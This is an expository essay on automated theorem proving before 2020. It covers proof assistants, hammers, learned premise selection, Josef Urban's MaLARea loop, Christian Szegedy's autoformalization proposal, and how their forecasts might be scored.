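# What researchers expected of automated mathematics before 2020, and how those expectations fared

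## Proof assistants, automated provers and machine learning before 2020

Automated mathematics is the use of computer programs to check, find or write mathematical proofs. In an early example from 1954, Martin Davis programmed the Johniac machine at the Institute for Advanced Study to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. Fifty years later a program could check the whole proof of the four-colour theorem, but people still had to supply the argument. From about 2003 a few researchers added machine learning, and some of them publicly predicted how far it would get and by when. Josef Urban, later of the Czech Technical University in Prague, trained learning programs on large collections of checked proofs. Christian Szegedy, at Google, hoped that neural networks would learn mathematics from ordinary text. Lawrence Paulson of Cambridge, who created the Isabelle system, expected machines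 to do much of the routine work but supply little of the insight.

### Formal proofs and the programs that check them

Mathematicians writing proofs for journals skip routine steps and trust the reader to share a great deal of context. In *Formal Proof*, Thomas Hales requires every logical inference in a formal proof to be checked all the way back to the axioms. Nobody does this by hand. By one calculation that he cites, writing out the number 1 in the primitive notation of Bourbaki's *Theory of Sets* takes more than four trillion symbols.

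A proof assistant is a program in which people write such proofs and a computer checks them. The main ones are Mizar, HOL Light, Isabelle, Coq and Lean. The user states a theorem and then, in most of these systems, gives commands such as "rewrite with this equation" or "split into two cases", which the program expands into elementary inferences. Only a small part of the program, the kernel, can create a theorem. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (Hales, 2014) puts the HOL Light kernel at about 400 lines of code, and the programming language prevents any other code from creating a theorem. A neural network can therefore suggest proof steps even if it is unreliable, because a bad suggestion wastes time but cannot make the kernel accept a false step.

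Everything the kernel has accepted goes into a formal library, where later proofs can build on it. Mizar's library dates from 1989. *Theorem Proving in Large Formal Mathematics as an Emerging AI Field* (Urban and Vyskočil, 2012) reports that by 2012 it held more than 50,000 theorems and 10,000 definitions. Mathematicians would call most of these theorems lemmas. Another frequently mentioned library is Flyspeck, the formal proof in HOL Light of Hales's theorem on the densest packing of equal spheres. The formalization took about 20 person-years.

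An automated theorem prover, unlike a proof assistant, searches for a proof by itself once the user has supplied axioms and a conjecture. It usually works in first-order logic, where statements can use "for all" and "there exists" about objects but not about functions or sets of those objects. Paulson (2022), in *Sledgehammer*, calls the usual contrast between "automatic" and "interactive" provers misleading, since it might leave one wondering why anybody bothers with the interactive kind. In his account, automatic provers solve hard one-shot problems in a weak language, while proof assistants are closer to editors, in which people build up tangled webs of definitions and theories and prove things along the way. The best-known success of automatic provers is the Robbins conjecture in algebra, which William McCune's program EQP proved in 1996. But such a program starts each problem from the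 axioms the user supplies, and somebody has to choose those from a library that may hold 50,000 theorems.

### One hammer call, step by step

A hammer is a tool that makes that decision and connects the two kinds of program. The name comes from Paulson's Sledgehammer, which linked Isabelle to outside provers and became fully operational in 2007. Kaliszyk and Urban (2012), in *Learning-Assisted Automated Reasoning with Flyspeck*, built a similar link for HOL Light, and one of their examples is small enough to follow from end to end. The lemma says that two real numbers are equal exactly when their inverses are equal:

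$$\forall x\, y.\;\; x = y \iff \mathrm{inv}\,x = \mathrm{inv}\,y$$

(HOL Light sets the inverse of 0 to 0, so the statement needs no exception.)

The user first states this goal. Without a hammer, the user then writes a short script of commands to prove it, like the human-written one in the Flyspeck library. A hammer lets the user ask for a proof instead.

The program then describes the goal by a list of features, which are properties that a person has chosen to record. Under Kaliszyk and Urban's method, the list for this lemma would include the type "real", the symbols for equality and inverse, and fragments of the formula with each variable replaced by its type, such as "inverse of a real". A ranking program compares this list with what it has stored about earlier theorems and their proofs, and ranks all the available facts in the library by likely usefulness.

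The hammer then selects the library facts most likely to help. Nobody knows in advance how many a proof will need, so the hammer typically prepares several versions of the problem, with the best 8, 32, 128 or 512 facts. A short list may omit a fact the proof needs, and a long one can severely hamper the prover. *Hammering towards QED* (Blanchette, Kaliszyk and colleagues, 2016) reports a test on 1,000 Mizar problems, averaging some 41,000 formulas each, in which the E prover solved 2% without a filter and 15% with a strict one. For the lemma about inverses, a single library fact is enough, inv(inv x) = x. Kaliszyk and Urban took the premises for this example from the recorded human proof, though, which had used seven facts, six of them logical bookkeeping.

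Before the prover can start, the hammer has to translate the problem from HOL Light's logic into the prover's simpler one. It tags every term with its type, so that the prover cannot treat a real number as a truth value, and adds a few general facts, such as that every truth value is either true or false.

The prover now searches for a proof. Most provers of this kind do this by assuming that the conjecture is false and deriving consequences until they reach a contradiction. If the lemma were false, some x and y would satisfy one side of the equivalence but not the other. If x = y but inv x ≠ inv y, substituting y for x gives a contradiction. If inv x = inv y but x ≠ y, taking inverses of both sides gives inv(inv x) = inv(inv y). The library fact reduces this to x = y, which contradicts x ≠ y and ends the search.

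HOL Light still has no theorem at this point, only an outside program's report that it has proved a translated version of the problem. Such reports can be wrong. Paulson recalls that the first version of Sledgehammer used an unsound translation and regularly returned "proofs" that would not run in Isabelle. So the hammer has to rebuild the proof inside the proof assistant. One way is to replay the prover's inferences one at a time. Sledgehammer originally used a cruder method. It discarded the proof, kept the list of facts the proof had used, and passed that list to Metis, a weaker prover whose steps all go through Isabelle's kernel. Metis could not compete with the big provers on large problems, but it could usually find a proof again when given only the axioms it needed. For the inverse lemma, it needs only one fact. Once the kernel has accepted the rebuilt proof, the lemma is a theorem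 like any other and can serve as a premise in the next call.

Hammers worked well on small lemmas but struggled with much else. Lagrange's theorem, which is taught in a first course in group theory, takes 30 lines in Mizar. Blanchette and colleagues describe how the prover SPASS could find a proof when given exactly the 25 premises it needed, but failed when the standard translation added another 135 formulas about types. No ranking program could select premises that precisely.

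### Where machine learning entered

Learning can help with that failure by choosing better premises before the search begins or by steering the search so that surplus premises do less harm.

Choosing the premises does not strictly require learning. The filter that Jia Meng and Paulson wrote for Isabelle scores each fact by a simple fraction,

$$\frac{r}{r+i},$$

where r is the number of symbols in the fact that already count as relevant and i is the number that do not. At the start, the relevant symbols are those of the goal. The fact inv(inv x) = x contains only inverse and equality, both of which occur in the lemma, so it gets a perfect score of 1. A fact about the inverse of a product also contains multiplication and gets 2/3. The filter picks the top scorers, adds their symbols to the relevant set and goes round again.

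A learned ranker uses past proofs instead. The oldest method, which Urban tried on Mizar in 2003, is naive Bayes. For a goal c with features F(c), it estimates how likely each fact f is to be needed:

$$P(f \mid F(c)) \;\propto\; P(f)\prod_{\varphi \in F(c)} P(\varphi \mid f)$$

The first factor reflects how often earlier proofs used f. The others reflect how often each feature φ appeared in theorems whose proofs used f. The method is "naive" because it treats features as independent, which they are not, but it makes up for this by training quickly. Speed matters because a person working in a proof assistant adds a new lemma every few minutes, and the next lemma often depends on the last. A ranker that takes a day to retrain would always be missing the most useful facts.

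Each finished proof supplies one training example. For the inverse lemma, the example would pair the lemma's features with the names of the lemma itself and the fact about double inverses. When a later goal shares those features, both names move up the ranking. One of the main disputes later was whether people should design the features at all or have a language model process the formula as text.

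Urban and Vyskočil point out that in most applications of machine learning, a prediction can only be checked against the recorded answer. A premise ranker, however, may well pick different premises from the human author's and still be right, and a prover can confirm this by finding a proof from them. In a 2005 experiment on Mizar, 329 of the 2,408 proofs that provers found from learned premises used fewer premises than the human originals.

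Learning can also be used inside the prover. At every step the prover must choose which formula to work on next from a growing set of derived formulas. This choice hardly matters with one premise, but with 512, a run of poor choices fills the memory with true but useless consequences. Bob Veroff's "hints" method steers the search towards formulas that helped in proofs of related problems, and Stephan Schulz built learned guidance into the E prover. Urban (2022), in *Combining Learning and Deduction over Formal Math Corpora*, calls premise selection high-level guidance and the choice of inferences low-level guidance, with a middle level between them. The low level is the harder engineering problem because a premise ranker runs once per call, whereas a learned guide inside the prover runs at every step. A slow guide reduces the number of inferences the prover can make, which can outweigh the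 benefit of choosing them better. As late as 2016, Blanchette and colleagues called such internal methods "still largely unexplored".

### Autoformalization

A hammer needs a goal already written in formal language, but most mathematics exists only as prose. Autoformalization is the automatic translation of that prose into a form a proof assistant can check. Szegedy (2019), in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, reserves the word for a system that can formalize significant portions of mathematics from natural language and verify the result. In his simplest design, a translation module proposes formal versions of a statement and a reasoning engine tries to prove them. Wu, Jiang and colleagues, in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, likewise count both specifications and proofs as the output of autoformalization.

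When a program translates a theorem and its proof into formal language, the kernel can check the proof against the formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement is faithful, meaning that it has the same meaning as the original text. A program that translated the inverse lemma as "if x = y then inv x = inv y" would, without raising an error, have produced a true and easily proved statement that omitted half of the lemma's content.

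A faithful formalization may also have to depart from the wording of the original. In October 2014 the mathematician Lasse Rempe-Gillen, curious about how much work formalization takes, posted a student exercise to a mailing list: if f(x) > x for every real x, then the sequence x, f(x), f(f(x)) and so on diverges to infinity. Three specialists soon formalized it, in Isabelle, Mizar and HOL Light, and all three noticed that the claim is false as posted. For example, if f(x) is x/2 for negative x and x + 1 otherwise, the sequence starting from −1 converges to 0. The missing assumption is that f is continuous, which Rempe-Gillen had used in his own sketch of the proof. Since a literal translation could not be proved, producing a useful one required guessing what he had in mind. Slides from the Topos Institute (2026) still list "Is the formalization the same?" and "Ensuring the proof proves"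 as separate challenges.

### What makes a forecast scorable

In 1992 Art Quaife, who had used a prover to develop set theory, wrote that the time would come when the Riemann hypothesis and Goldbach's conjecture would be "fair game" for automated reasoning programs. This forecast, quoted by Urban and Vyskočil, cannot be scored, because it gives no date and it is unclear what event would fulfil it.

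Urban made a much more testable prediction in a 2013 interview with Luke Muehlhauser, *Josef Urban on Machine Learning and Automated Reasoning*. He predicted that within 20 years provers with learned guidance would prove 80% of the top-level lemmas in both the Flyspeck and Mizar libraries, up from 47% and 40% respectively, on the same hardware and the same versions of the libraries. The prediction has a deadline of 2033, and anyone with the old files can test it.

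Even a forecast as good as Urban's can fail as worded but be right in substance. Suppose a system reaches 80% on both libraries with a thousand times the computing power. This wouldn't meet Urban's terms, since he excluded gains from faster machines, but automation would have proved the lemmas much as he expected. The wording and the substance of a forecast therefore need separate verdicts. Besides right and wrong, a verdict can be "not yet tested", for forecasts whose date is still ahead and for those nobody has tested. A claim that machines will never do something doesn't need a date, because one clear counterexample refutes it, but it does need a definition of what would count as a counterexample.

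Szegedy's forecast dates from 2019, although the final paper, Szegedy (2020), went online on 17 July 2020 in the proceedings of a conference held that year. A draft with the same title, dated July 2019, already contains the forecast that machines would surpass humans in general reasoning "in the next decade". In April 2019, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard reported in an online chat among Lean users that Szegedy had told him computers would be better than humans within ten years (Barton and Buzzard 2019). A decade counted from the draft ends in July 2029.

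## Josef Urban's case for learning joined to proof search

Urban's forecasts came out of an argument he had been making since his doctorate. Urban (2004), in *Exploring and Combining Deductive and Inductive Reasoning in Large Libraries*, divides artificial intelligence into two fields, deduction and learning. Deductive programs, such as automated provers, draw only correct conclusions, but one false axiom can spoil everything they derive. Learning programs tolerate bad data but usually cannot show that their guesses are right. To join the two, Urban wanted a body of knowledge large enough to learn from and precise enough to reason in, and a library of formal mathematics was the natural candidate.

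Urban also thought provers needed learning. Urban and Vyskočil point out that mathematicians constantly use their extensive knowledge of their subject, often through rules of thumb. No mathematician has to work like a prover designed for problems with a handful of axioms, which neither uses earlier results nor stores new ones. Kaliszyk and Urban found a precedent in Henri Poincaré, who described mathematical invention as partly random exploration, guided by intuition and then confirmed by critical evaluation. In Urban's systems, a program trained on old proofs guides the exploration and a prover confirms the results.

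### Learning from the prover's own proofs

A hammer ranks the premises for one goal and calls a prover. Urban's MaLARea (Machine Learner for Automated Reasoning) does this for a whole set of problems and learns from each proof it finds. A failed attempt can also help if it produces a countermodel, a structure in which the chosen premises hold but the conjecture does not, because this proves that the premises were insufficient. The program then retrains and retries the unsolved problems, repeating the cycle.

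Kaliszyk and Urban (2013) explain in *MizAR 40 for Mizar 40* why they expected so much from this loop. In most machine learning, more data improves the methods, but in theorem proving better methods also produce more data, because each new proof is a correct example that nobody had to write. These examples can be better than human proofs, some of which are easy for people but hopeless for a prover. A ranker that learns from such human proofs will recommend premises the prover cannot use.

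One machine proof described by Urban and Vyskočil concerns a complex sequence $c_n = a_n + i\,b_n$. The theorem says that if $c_n$ converges, then $a_n$ and $b_n$ converge too, and

$$\lim a_n = \mathrm{Re}(\lim c_n), \qquad \lim b_n = \mathrm{Im}(\lim c_n).$$

To prove the two equations, the human author went back to the definition of a limit and found a suitable n for each ε. The program instead combined two facts already in the library, that $\lim c_n = \lim a_n + i \lim b_n$ for convergent $a_n$ and $b_n$, and that $\mathrm{Re}(a+ib)=a$. Taking real and imaginary parts then finishes the proof. The proof isn't deep, but it is the kind of shortcut a mathematician who knew the library well would take, and the program found it among tens of thousands of facts.

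The loop also amplifies mistakes. In an unpublished experiment in 2007, MaLARea quickly solved every problem in a set exported from Isabelle, including some that should have been hard. Paulson traced this to a deliberate simplification in how the export encoded types. It had made the axioms inconsistent, so any statement could be proved from them. After finding the contradiction, MaLARea used it to solve further problems where an ordinary prover would have missed it. Isabelle's kernel would have rejected these proofs, but MaLARea learned from the outside provers' reports, which the kernel had not checked.

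For *MizAR 40*, Kaliszyk and Urban ran six passes of the loop over a fixed library, the 57,897 theorems in Mizar's. The first pass, which used the premises of the human proofs, gave 27,842 machine proofs. The next five added 1,677, 1,370, 710, 411 and 155. The passes differed in provers and time limits, so these counts are not strictly comparable, but the gains were clearly shrinking. Further progress would require better learners, better provers or more mathematics.

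### What the success rates measure

Urban based his optimism largely on how many library theorems such systems could prove again. The main figures are:

| Library and year | Theorems | Limit per theorem | Program chooses premises | Premises come from the human proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mizar, 2003 | 33,527 | 40 s on one processor | about 14% | about 33% (300 s) |
| Flyspeck, 2012 | 14,185 | 30 s on 14 processors | 39% | 50% |
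| Flyspeck, 2013 | over 14,000 | 30 s, 14 methods in parallel | 47% | not reported |
| Mizar, 2013 | 57,897 | 30 s on 14 processors | 40.6% | 48% (one prover, 300 s) |

The relevant column for Urban's argument is the one in which the program chooses the premises, given only a theorem's statement and the library. In the other column, it also gets the list of facts that the human author used, which removes most of the need for intuition.

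For the 2003 experiment, Urban trained naive Bayes on the symbols in each theorem and passed its suggestions to the prover SPASS. In *Learning-Assisted Theorem Proving and Formalization*, the slides for a later talk, he reports that the first 100 suggestions contained about 70% of the facts used in the human proofs. His journal article on the experiment, *MPTP* (Urban, 2004), reports that SPASS proved 11,222 theorems when given the premises from the human proofs. That is a third of the library, or 41% of the 27,449 theorems that the translation could handle, so accounts of the run give both percentages. The computers had 700 MHz processors, and Urban limited later runs to 40 seconds after finding that this was enough for about 90% of the problems SPASS could solve.

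These first numbers were shaky, because in 625 of the problems SPASS found that the conjecture did not follow from the premises. The translation must have lost something. In 2005 Urban repeated the experiment with a more careful translation, on 12,529 theorems from articles that did not rely on Mizar's built-in arithmetic. No such cases turned up, and the provers solved 39% of the problems with premises chosen by people and 19% with premises chosen by machine learning.

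The experiments of 2012 and 2013 imitated the work of someone adding the next theorem to the library. For each theorem, the ranker could learn only from earlier proofs, and the prover could use only earlier facts. Later proofs would have given the ranker an unfair advantage, because they often cite the theorem in question and so reveal which facts are used alongside it.

In the Mizar experiment, each of the 14 "methods" combined a way of ranking premises, a cut-off between 64 and 1,024 premises, and one of three provers. The best single method proved 27.3% of the theorems. The other 13 raised the total to 40.6% because they failed on different problems. Reaching that total took up to seven minutes of processor time per theorem. The best earlier result on the whole library was 18%, also from a single method, so the comparable figure is 27.3%.

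Better learning accounts for only part of that improvement. On a subset of 2,061 theorems, Kaliszyk and Urban's best method solved 1,059 in 30 seconds. With an older version of the Vampire prover and a five-second limit, the same method solved 726, about as many as the best earlier ranker had solved in a similar test. But the earlier ranker was too slow for the whole library, while the new ones could train on all of it in one to three seconds. Some of the improvement in the provers also came from automated search. Urban's program BliStr had evolved new search strategies for the E prover that raised E's performance on a related benchmark by 25%.

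The theorems the machines proved were also the easier ones. They proved 56% of the Mizar theorems, counting proofs from both human and learned premises. But among the library's named theorems, the ones they proved accounted for only 23.2% of the lines of human proof. People had also already done much of the work by dividing the mathematics into lemmas, each within reach of the ones before it. For a deep theorem, deciding which lemmas to state can be most of the problem. Urban acknowledged in his interview with Muehlhauser that the Flyspeck lemmas a machine could prove had to be quite easy to prove from what the library already contained.

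### Brute force, insight and the 2016 exchange

In February 2016, members of the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list argued about whether such methods could ever amount to insight. In the thread *Talk on Formal Verification*, David McAllester (2016) brought up AlphaGo, the Go program just described in *Nature*. He wrote that Go seems to need intuition not backed by a complete case analysis, and that AlphaGo used a neural network to propose moves. The logician Harvey Friedman understood Paulson to be making a real distinction between creative insight and brute force helped by pattern matching, and he pressed Urban on where that distinction might lie.

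In a reply on 14 February in *Talk on Formal Verification*, Urban (2016) argued that provers could handle lemmas over large libraries because they combined brute force with some high-level intuition learned from those libraries. He saw no reason why programs should not eventually extract "all sorts of guiding patterns" from formal texts, and later from informal ones. He accepted that the distinction between brute force and insight was meaningful, but expected it to blur as the learned part improved and eliminated more of the search. The approach was new, and nobody yet knew its limits.

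The best evidence for this was premise selection. In early 2003, nobody knew whether a program could pick useful facts for a new conjecture out of some 80,000. In his slides, Urban recalls the suspicion, which he associates with Roger Penrose, that this might be a mysterious power of mathematicians. A simple statistical method did it tolerably well, and Urban expected programs to take on other tasks thought to require insight.

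His group was already moving learning from the choice of premises into the proof search. MaLeCoP, a prototype from 2011, used a learned adviser to help choose the next inference. The adviser was about 1,000 times slower than an inference step, so it could be used only at crucial points, but the prover still needed on average 20 times fewer inferences to find a proof. A faster version in 2015 improved on the untrained prover by about 15% on another set of problems, counting the time spent on advice. These results were real progress, but they were far from showing that the same approach could invent a definition or a new theory. Urban and Vyskočil themselves quote a reviewer, Desmond Fearnley-Sander, who said that the real work of proving a deep theorem lies in developing the theory around it.

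Urban told Friedman that he saw no good way to prove such beliefs, so he expressed his as a bet that a program would prove a particular theorem about well-orderings within 20 years. On 13 February he had called that bet "just a wild guess". He based it on what his systems could already do with Mizar, how quickly they had improved and what his group might try soon, and used no statistical model.

Friedman then asked about a much harder problem, Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s using a great deal of modern number theory. If a machine had a good library covering the undergraduate and graduate curriculum and was given the statement of the theorem, when would it produce a proof? Urban said he had private opinions but would leave such public predictions "to the Singularity crowd". He later did give dates. In *Training ENIGMAs, CoPs, and Other Thinking Creatures* (2022),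 he estimated a human-assisted formalization by 2050 and a fully automated proof by 2070, while noting that the latter is hard to define precisely.

### Textbooks and stronger AI in the 2013 interview

Urban had been bolder about ordinary mathematical language. He told Muehlhauser in 2013 that provers were held back because they reasoned weakly in large theories and could not understand mathematics as people write it. He thought the two problems were connected, because authors skip steps that a program must be able to fill in before it can read the text.

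He proposed another loop, in which a program would learn to translate texts into formal mathematics by training on texts paired with their formal versions. A large library would supply the background knowledge that authors leave out, and a strong prover would fill the gaps in their arguments. Each newly translated text would then become training data for both the translator and the prover. He expected progress like that of Google Translate, which had started poor and gradually improved, and said that once the process began it might "snowball". On these grounds he believed that machines could learn to read most mathematical textbooks within 20 years. The year before, he and Vyskočil had admitted that people considered formalizing whole papers outlandish, but said that people had thought the same about automated proving over large libraries before the experiments of 2003.

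Urban also thought that reading textbooks would teach machines how mathematicians think. He hoped that a program could learn from enough examples what phrases such as "by analogy" or "using diagonalization" mean in different contexts, and then use those methods itself. He thought the same work might eventually lead to a better understanding of natural language and to "strong AI for other sciences", since mathematics is the only field whose language has a complete formal meaning. He gave no date for this. He said that AI predictions usually come true, but often later than expected, and that 20 years was not long in a field where a few determined people did most of the work. When Muehlhauser asked about jobs, Urban answered that mathematicians had no reason to fear AI, at least for now, and that anyone who had tried to write formal proofs was praying for better automation.

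### What the position predicts and what it leaves open

Urban's argument implies that programs combining learning with proof search should beat programs that use only one of them. In the interview, he called interleaving the two the strongest approach to proving in large libraries. His argument also implies that success rates on a fixed library should keep rising as the learning improves, and he bet on rates of 60% and 80%. In the later talk, he gave the rate for current methods as 45–50%.

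The strength of Urban's prediction about hybrids depends on what counts as deduction. Suppose a language model writes a whole proof and a kernel only checks it. If checking counts as deduction, this is a hybrid system and Urban's view is almost impossible to refute. If the deductive half has to search for proofs, as the provers in his own systems did, the success of such a model would count against his view. His 2016 post suggests the stricter reading, because he described intuition as pruning a brute-force search.

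The argument does not depend on any particular learner. By 2013 Urban's group had tried naive Bayes, nearest neighbours, kernel methods and random forests, and in later slides he listed neural networks from Google Research among the recent improvements. He told Muehlhauser that he didn't really know how good provers would be in 20 years, and that somebody might come up with a completely new approach. The argument also includes no estimate of how much computing power the learning will need. The final evaluation for *MizAR 40* took about a week on one 48-core server, but a learner that needed thousands of times more computation would still be consistent with Urban's argument.

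Urban was also not as sure that formal theories were the best training material as his systems might suggest. On one slide, he credited them with "deep non-contradictory semantics" and then asked whether this was "better than scanning books?"

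## Christian Szegedy's case for learning mathematics from text

Urban had left open whether formal theories were better training material than scanned books. Christian Szegedy thought that a strong system would need the books. He had worked on image recognition before turning to mathematics, and by 2019 his group at Google Research was training neural networks to prove theorems in HOL Light. In his draft of July 2019, Szegedy argued that building a superhuman mathematician first offered the best chance of creating a machine that could reason generally, and that this mathematician would have to learn from papers and textbooks as people write them.

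### Why formal libraries were not enough

Szegedy defined mathematics broadly enough to include anything that someone can specify precisely, so he counted verifying a computer program and deriving the consequences of a physical model as mathematical reasoning. He thought a program that could learn to reason in any branch of mathematics could probably learn to cope with all sciences "once they are formalized precisely". That condition is demanding, because stating a scientific question precisely is often much of the work. But Szegedy used "formalization" for any process that turns an informal description into something a machine can execute, so a system that had mastered it would do part of that work itself.

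He thought existing provers could not develop into such a system because people had written most of their search rules by hand. One type, the SAT-solver, decides whether a formula built from true-or-false variables can be true. A SAT-solver produced a 200-terabyte proof that settled an open problem about Pythagorean triples, but no SAT-solver can prove that a + b = b + a for all whole numbers, which covers infinitely many cases. First-order provers and hammers can, but Szegedy saw no prospect that they would keep improving by themselves. He wanted a system that "tries to avoid the use of hand-crafted features or algorithms for special purposes", because a more generic design would have more room to improve.

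A generic learner needs a great deal of material. Besides Mizar's library, Szegedy counted over 70,000 theorems in a collection for Coq and about 30,000 in the HOL Light libraries, including Flyspeck. These collections are tiny compared with the mathematical literature, and he thought it highly unlikely that people would formalize a significant portion of the rest in the coming decades without much better automation. A system limited to formal mathematics would run short of statements for training and testing. People would also have to formalize each new field by hand before the system could work in it.

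One way around the shortage would be to let the machine set its own problems. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, had learned go, chess and shogi by playing only against itself. But in a game the opponent supplies the problems. A program that explores mathematics alone can derive true statements forever, nearly all of them worthless, so it needs a measure of "interestingness" to decide which to pursue. Szegedy knew of no such measure. What mathematicians find interesting depends on context and changes over time, and nobody can tell in advance which fields will have applications. A program that followed its own measure might also develop definitions so unlike ours that people could hardly read or evaluate the resulting "alien mathematics". In human mathematics, people have already chosen the statements and can understand the results.

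Szegedy wrote that formal-only training might still be possible if somebody found a concise definition of interestingness. His argument also gives little reason to reject a compromise in which people write the formal statements and the machine finds all the proofs, except that people would have to write a very large number of statements.

Szegedy's last premise was that translating and proving should improve each other. A better prover can fill larger gaps in the informal arguments being translated. A better translator turns more of the literature into formal statements, which give the prover more to learn from. He therefore expected one system to learn both skills more easily than two systems would learn them separately. He credited Urban, who had proposed much the same loop in 2013, with pioneering the subject. But unlike Urban, he hoped to start with hardly any informal texts paired with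 formal translations. He also called most earlier work on first-order proving "relatively irrelevant" to his proposal.

### From a page image to a theorem

Szegedy thought that the simplest design, in which a translator writes out formal statements for a prover to test, was unlikely to work. A paper may rely on an assumption made many pages earlier, leave its basic definitions to a textbook, or use one term in several slightly different senses. It may also contain errors that any human reader would silently correct. He listed four ways in which training such a system could fail, and proposed a less direct route. (Three years later he was one of the co-authors when Wu and colleagues tried the direct route with large language models, which translated 25.3% of a set of competition problems perfectly.)

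His alternative relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network assigns to a statement, and training should give statements with similar meanings similar vectors. The translator then doesn't have to write a formal statement at all. It only has to predict roughly what vector the right one would have. If p is the picture of a page and t(p) is its correct formalization, which nobody has written yet, the aim is

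$$a_\xi(p) \approx e_\theta(t(p)),$$

where $a_\xi$ is the translator, $e_\theta$ is the network that embeds formal statements, and ξ and θ are the numbers that training adjusts. One sentence usually has several correct formalizations. Because they mean almost the same thing, their vectors should lie close together, and a single prediction can serve for all of them.

Szegedy chose pictures of pages as the input because mathematical texts are full of formulas and diagrams, which plain text represents badly. He also reasoned that a system working from the same pages as human readers would avoid many unexpected failures.

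Training begins with pretraining the networks on unlabelled material. With formal statements, a network might predict a hidden part of a formula, or which lemma would help prove a statement. A single proof can expand into a great many elementary steps, each a true formula, so there is more material for this than the number of theorems suggests. With page images, a network might predict a covered part of a formula, or pick the right continuation for a page cut in half.

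The system next needs some initial connection between informal and formal mathematics, and Szegedy suggested starting with a dictionary. The initial formal library would contain fewer than a thousand definitions, which people could match to their ordinary names without too much effort. The program could then compare statements by the concepts they mention. The book on the Kepler proof also has labels that match a few hundred of its statements to the formal versions, which is too few to train a translator but enough to test one. Another idea came from translation between natural languages, where researchers had trained systems without paired texts by requiring that a sentence translated into another language and back come out nearly unchanged.

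After this preparation the main loop can start:

1. The translator turns each page into a target vector.
2. A third network guides an exploration that starts from theorems already proved and applies rules of inference, trying to reach statements whose vectors are close to the targets. Every statement it reaches is true, because each step is a valid inference.
3. When a statement lands close enough to a target, the program treats it as a candidate translation of that page and checks that it is not trivial.
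4. The candidates that pass become new training examples for the translator. The other two networks retrain as well, and the loop starts again.

An exploration that misses its target is still useful, because the program can treat the statement it reached as the original goal, which gives it an example of a successful search.

The candidates are already theorems, so step 3 uses a prover to reject the ones that are too easy. Szegedy proposed trying to prove each candidate without the facts that the text presents as helpful. If that is easy, the candidate is probably a mistranslation. Suppose the page contains the lemma x = y ⟺ inv x = inv y and mentions that inv(inv x) = x. The incomplete version "if x = y then inv x = inv y" follows by substitution alone, so the check would reject it. The other half, "if inv x = inv y then x = y", is just as incomplete but would pass, because it depends on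 the fact about double inverses.

Szegedy suggested further checks, such as translating each candidate back into ordinary language and comparing it with the original. He still called the filtering of candidates one of the weakest points of his proposal, and said it was highly uncertain how much initial matching the loop would need before it could improve by itself.

He was more confident that the prover would need little special machinery. Proof assistants have commands that run elaborate algorithms, for instance to solve systems of polynomial equations, and a learning system could hardly invent a computer algebra package from scratch. But people discovered the vast majority of sophisticated mathematics without computers, so Szegedy hoped that a program could approach human performance using little more than rewriting and simple propositional logic.

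### What the optimism rested on

Szegedy thought autoformalization was realistic "within years", citing recent progress in search and in language processing. His main example of search was AlphaZero, whose go network had fewer than 50 million parameters and in a few days learned more about the game than generations of professionals had. He acknowledged that mathematics is harder because a prover has no opponent, has more possible moves as its library grows, learns almost nothing from a failed proof attempt, and may not be able to carry skill in one field over to another.

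Szegedy's group had been working on the proving half for several years. In 2016 the DeepMath project, which included Urban, applied neural networks to premise selection in Mizar. One network turned the goal into a vector, another did the same for a possible premise, and a third scored the pair, so nobody had to design features by hand. Szegedy claimed only "some initial improvements" for it. In 2017 another project put a neural network inside the E prover to choose which formula to work on next. This improved the prover, but the method was inefficient because even simple proofs required many runs of the network.

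HOList, from 2019, let a network operate HOL Light directly. The network received a goal and ranked the available commands and premises. HOL Light then carried out the chosen step and reported success or returned the remaining subgoals. DeepHOL, the prover the group built on HOList, learned from the proofs it found. Representing formulas as graphs instead of sequences of symbols raised its success rate by 40% in relative terms.

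*A Promising Path To Autoformalization and General AI*, Szegedy's slides for a July 2020 talk, gave results for HOL Light's core library and its multivariate analysis. A network trained to imitate human proofs proved 50% of the theorems, one that learned by trial and error without human proofs proved 56%, and a combination of the two methods proved 60%. Cumulatively, the trial-and-error training proved 70%. The 56% result was the most encouraging for Szegedy's position because it suggested that a prover could learn without human proofs. But it still needed theorem statements written by humans, and, as he noted in the draft, a large fraction of those had to have short proofs.

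The slides also include an example that Szegedy labelled "cherry picked", a lemma in topology whose human proof takes more than 20 lines. DeepHOL proved it with a single command, which passed five library facts to MESON, a first-order prover built into HOL Light. The network chose the command and the facts, and MESON did the rest by conventional search, much as in a hammer. The proof therefore depended on a kind of prover that Szegedy had described in the draft as relatively weak and expected to become unnecessary.

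For the language half of his case, Szegedy relied on work from outside mathematics. Since 2017, a new type of neural network, the transformer, and pretraining on huge amounts of text had led to rapid progress in translation and reading comprehension. On one well-known reading test, programs had reached roughly human scores. Computing power was also getting cheaper. But no program in this work had turned mathematical prose into formal statements on a useful scale. Szegedy had evidence that provers and language processing were each improving, and he inferred that combining them would work. Most of the automatic proofs were also short. In one experiment, a network had written proofs of several thousand steps without error, but only in a limited setting and after a carefully designed sequence of artificial exercises.

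By the summer of 2020, the evidence from language models had become stronger. A transformer had learned to find symbolic integrals, and the largest models had become much larger. Szegedy's slides list BERT-Large (2018) at 340 million parameters and GPT-3 (2020) at 175 billion. The first of his ideas for the future was to pretrain large models on all available mathematics, formal and informal. A year earlier, he had been unsure whether having a network write formulas directly would help with anything more complicated than simple terms.

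### The forecasts of 2019 and 2020

In the introduction to the 2019 draft, Szegedy wrote that "in the next decade, we will see machines to surpass humans in general reasoning". He expected autoformalization systems to begin by checking papers and improving mathematical search. He thought machines would reach human or superhuman skill at solving problems "very soon after" the first successful system, and mathematicians would mostly pose interesting questions and give the machines high-level direction.

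The published version, in the conference volume *Intelligent Computer Mathematics* (Benzmüller and Miller, 2020), is about half as long and more cautious:

| Subject | July 2019 | July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | machines "surpass humans" "in the next decade" | automated systems "rival humans" "in the coming years" |
| Human-level mathematical reasoning | autoformalization "enables" it "in the next decade" | autoformalization "could enable" it "in the next decade" |
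| Problem solving after autoformalization | human or superhuman, "very soon after" | no forecast |
| Hand-crafted features and special algorithms | the system should try to avoid them | no such statement |
| Learning to translate and prove together | easier than learning either alone | "could be easier" in the main argument, but still "easier" in the conclusions |
| Most suitable proof assistants | HOL Light, HOL4, Isabelle | the HOL systems, Isabelle, Coq, Lean |

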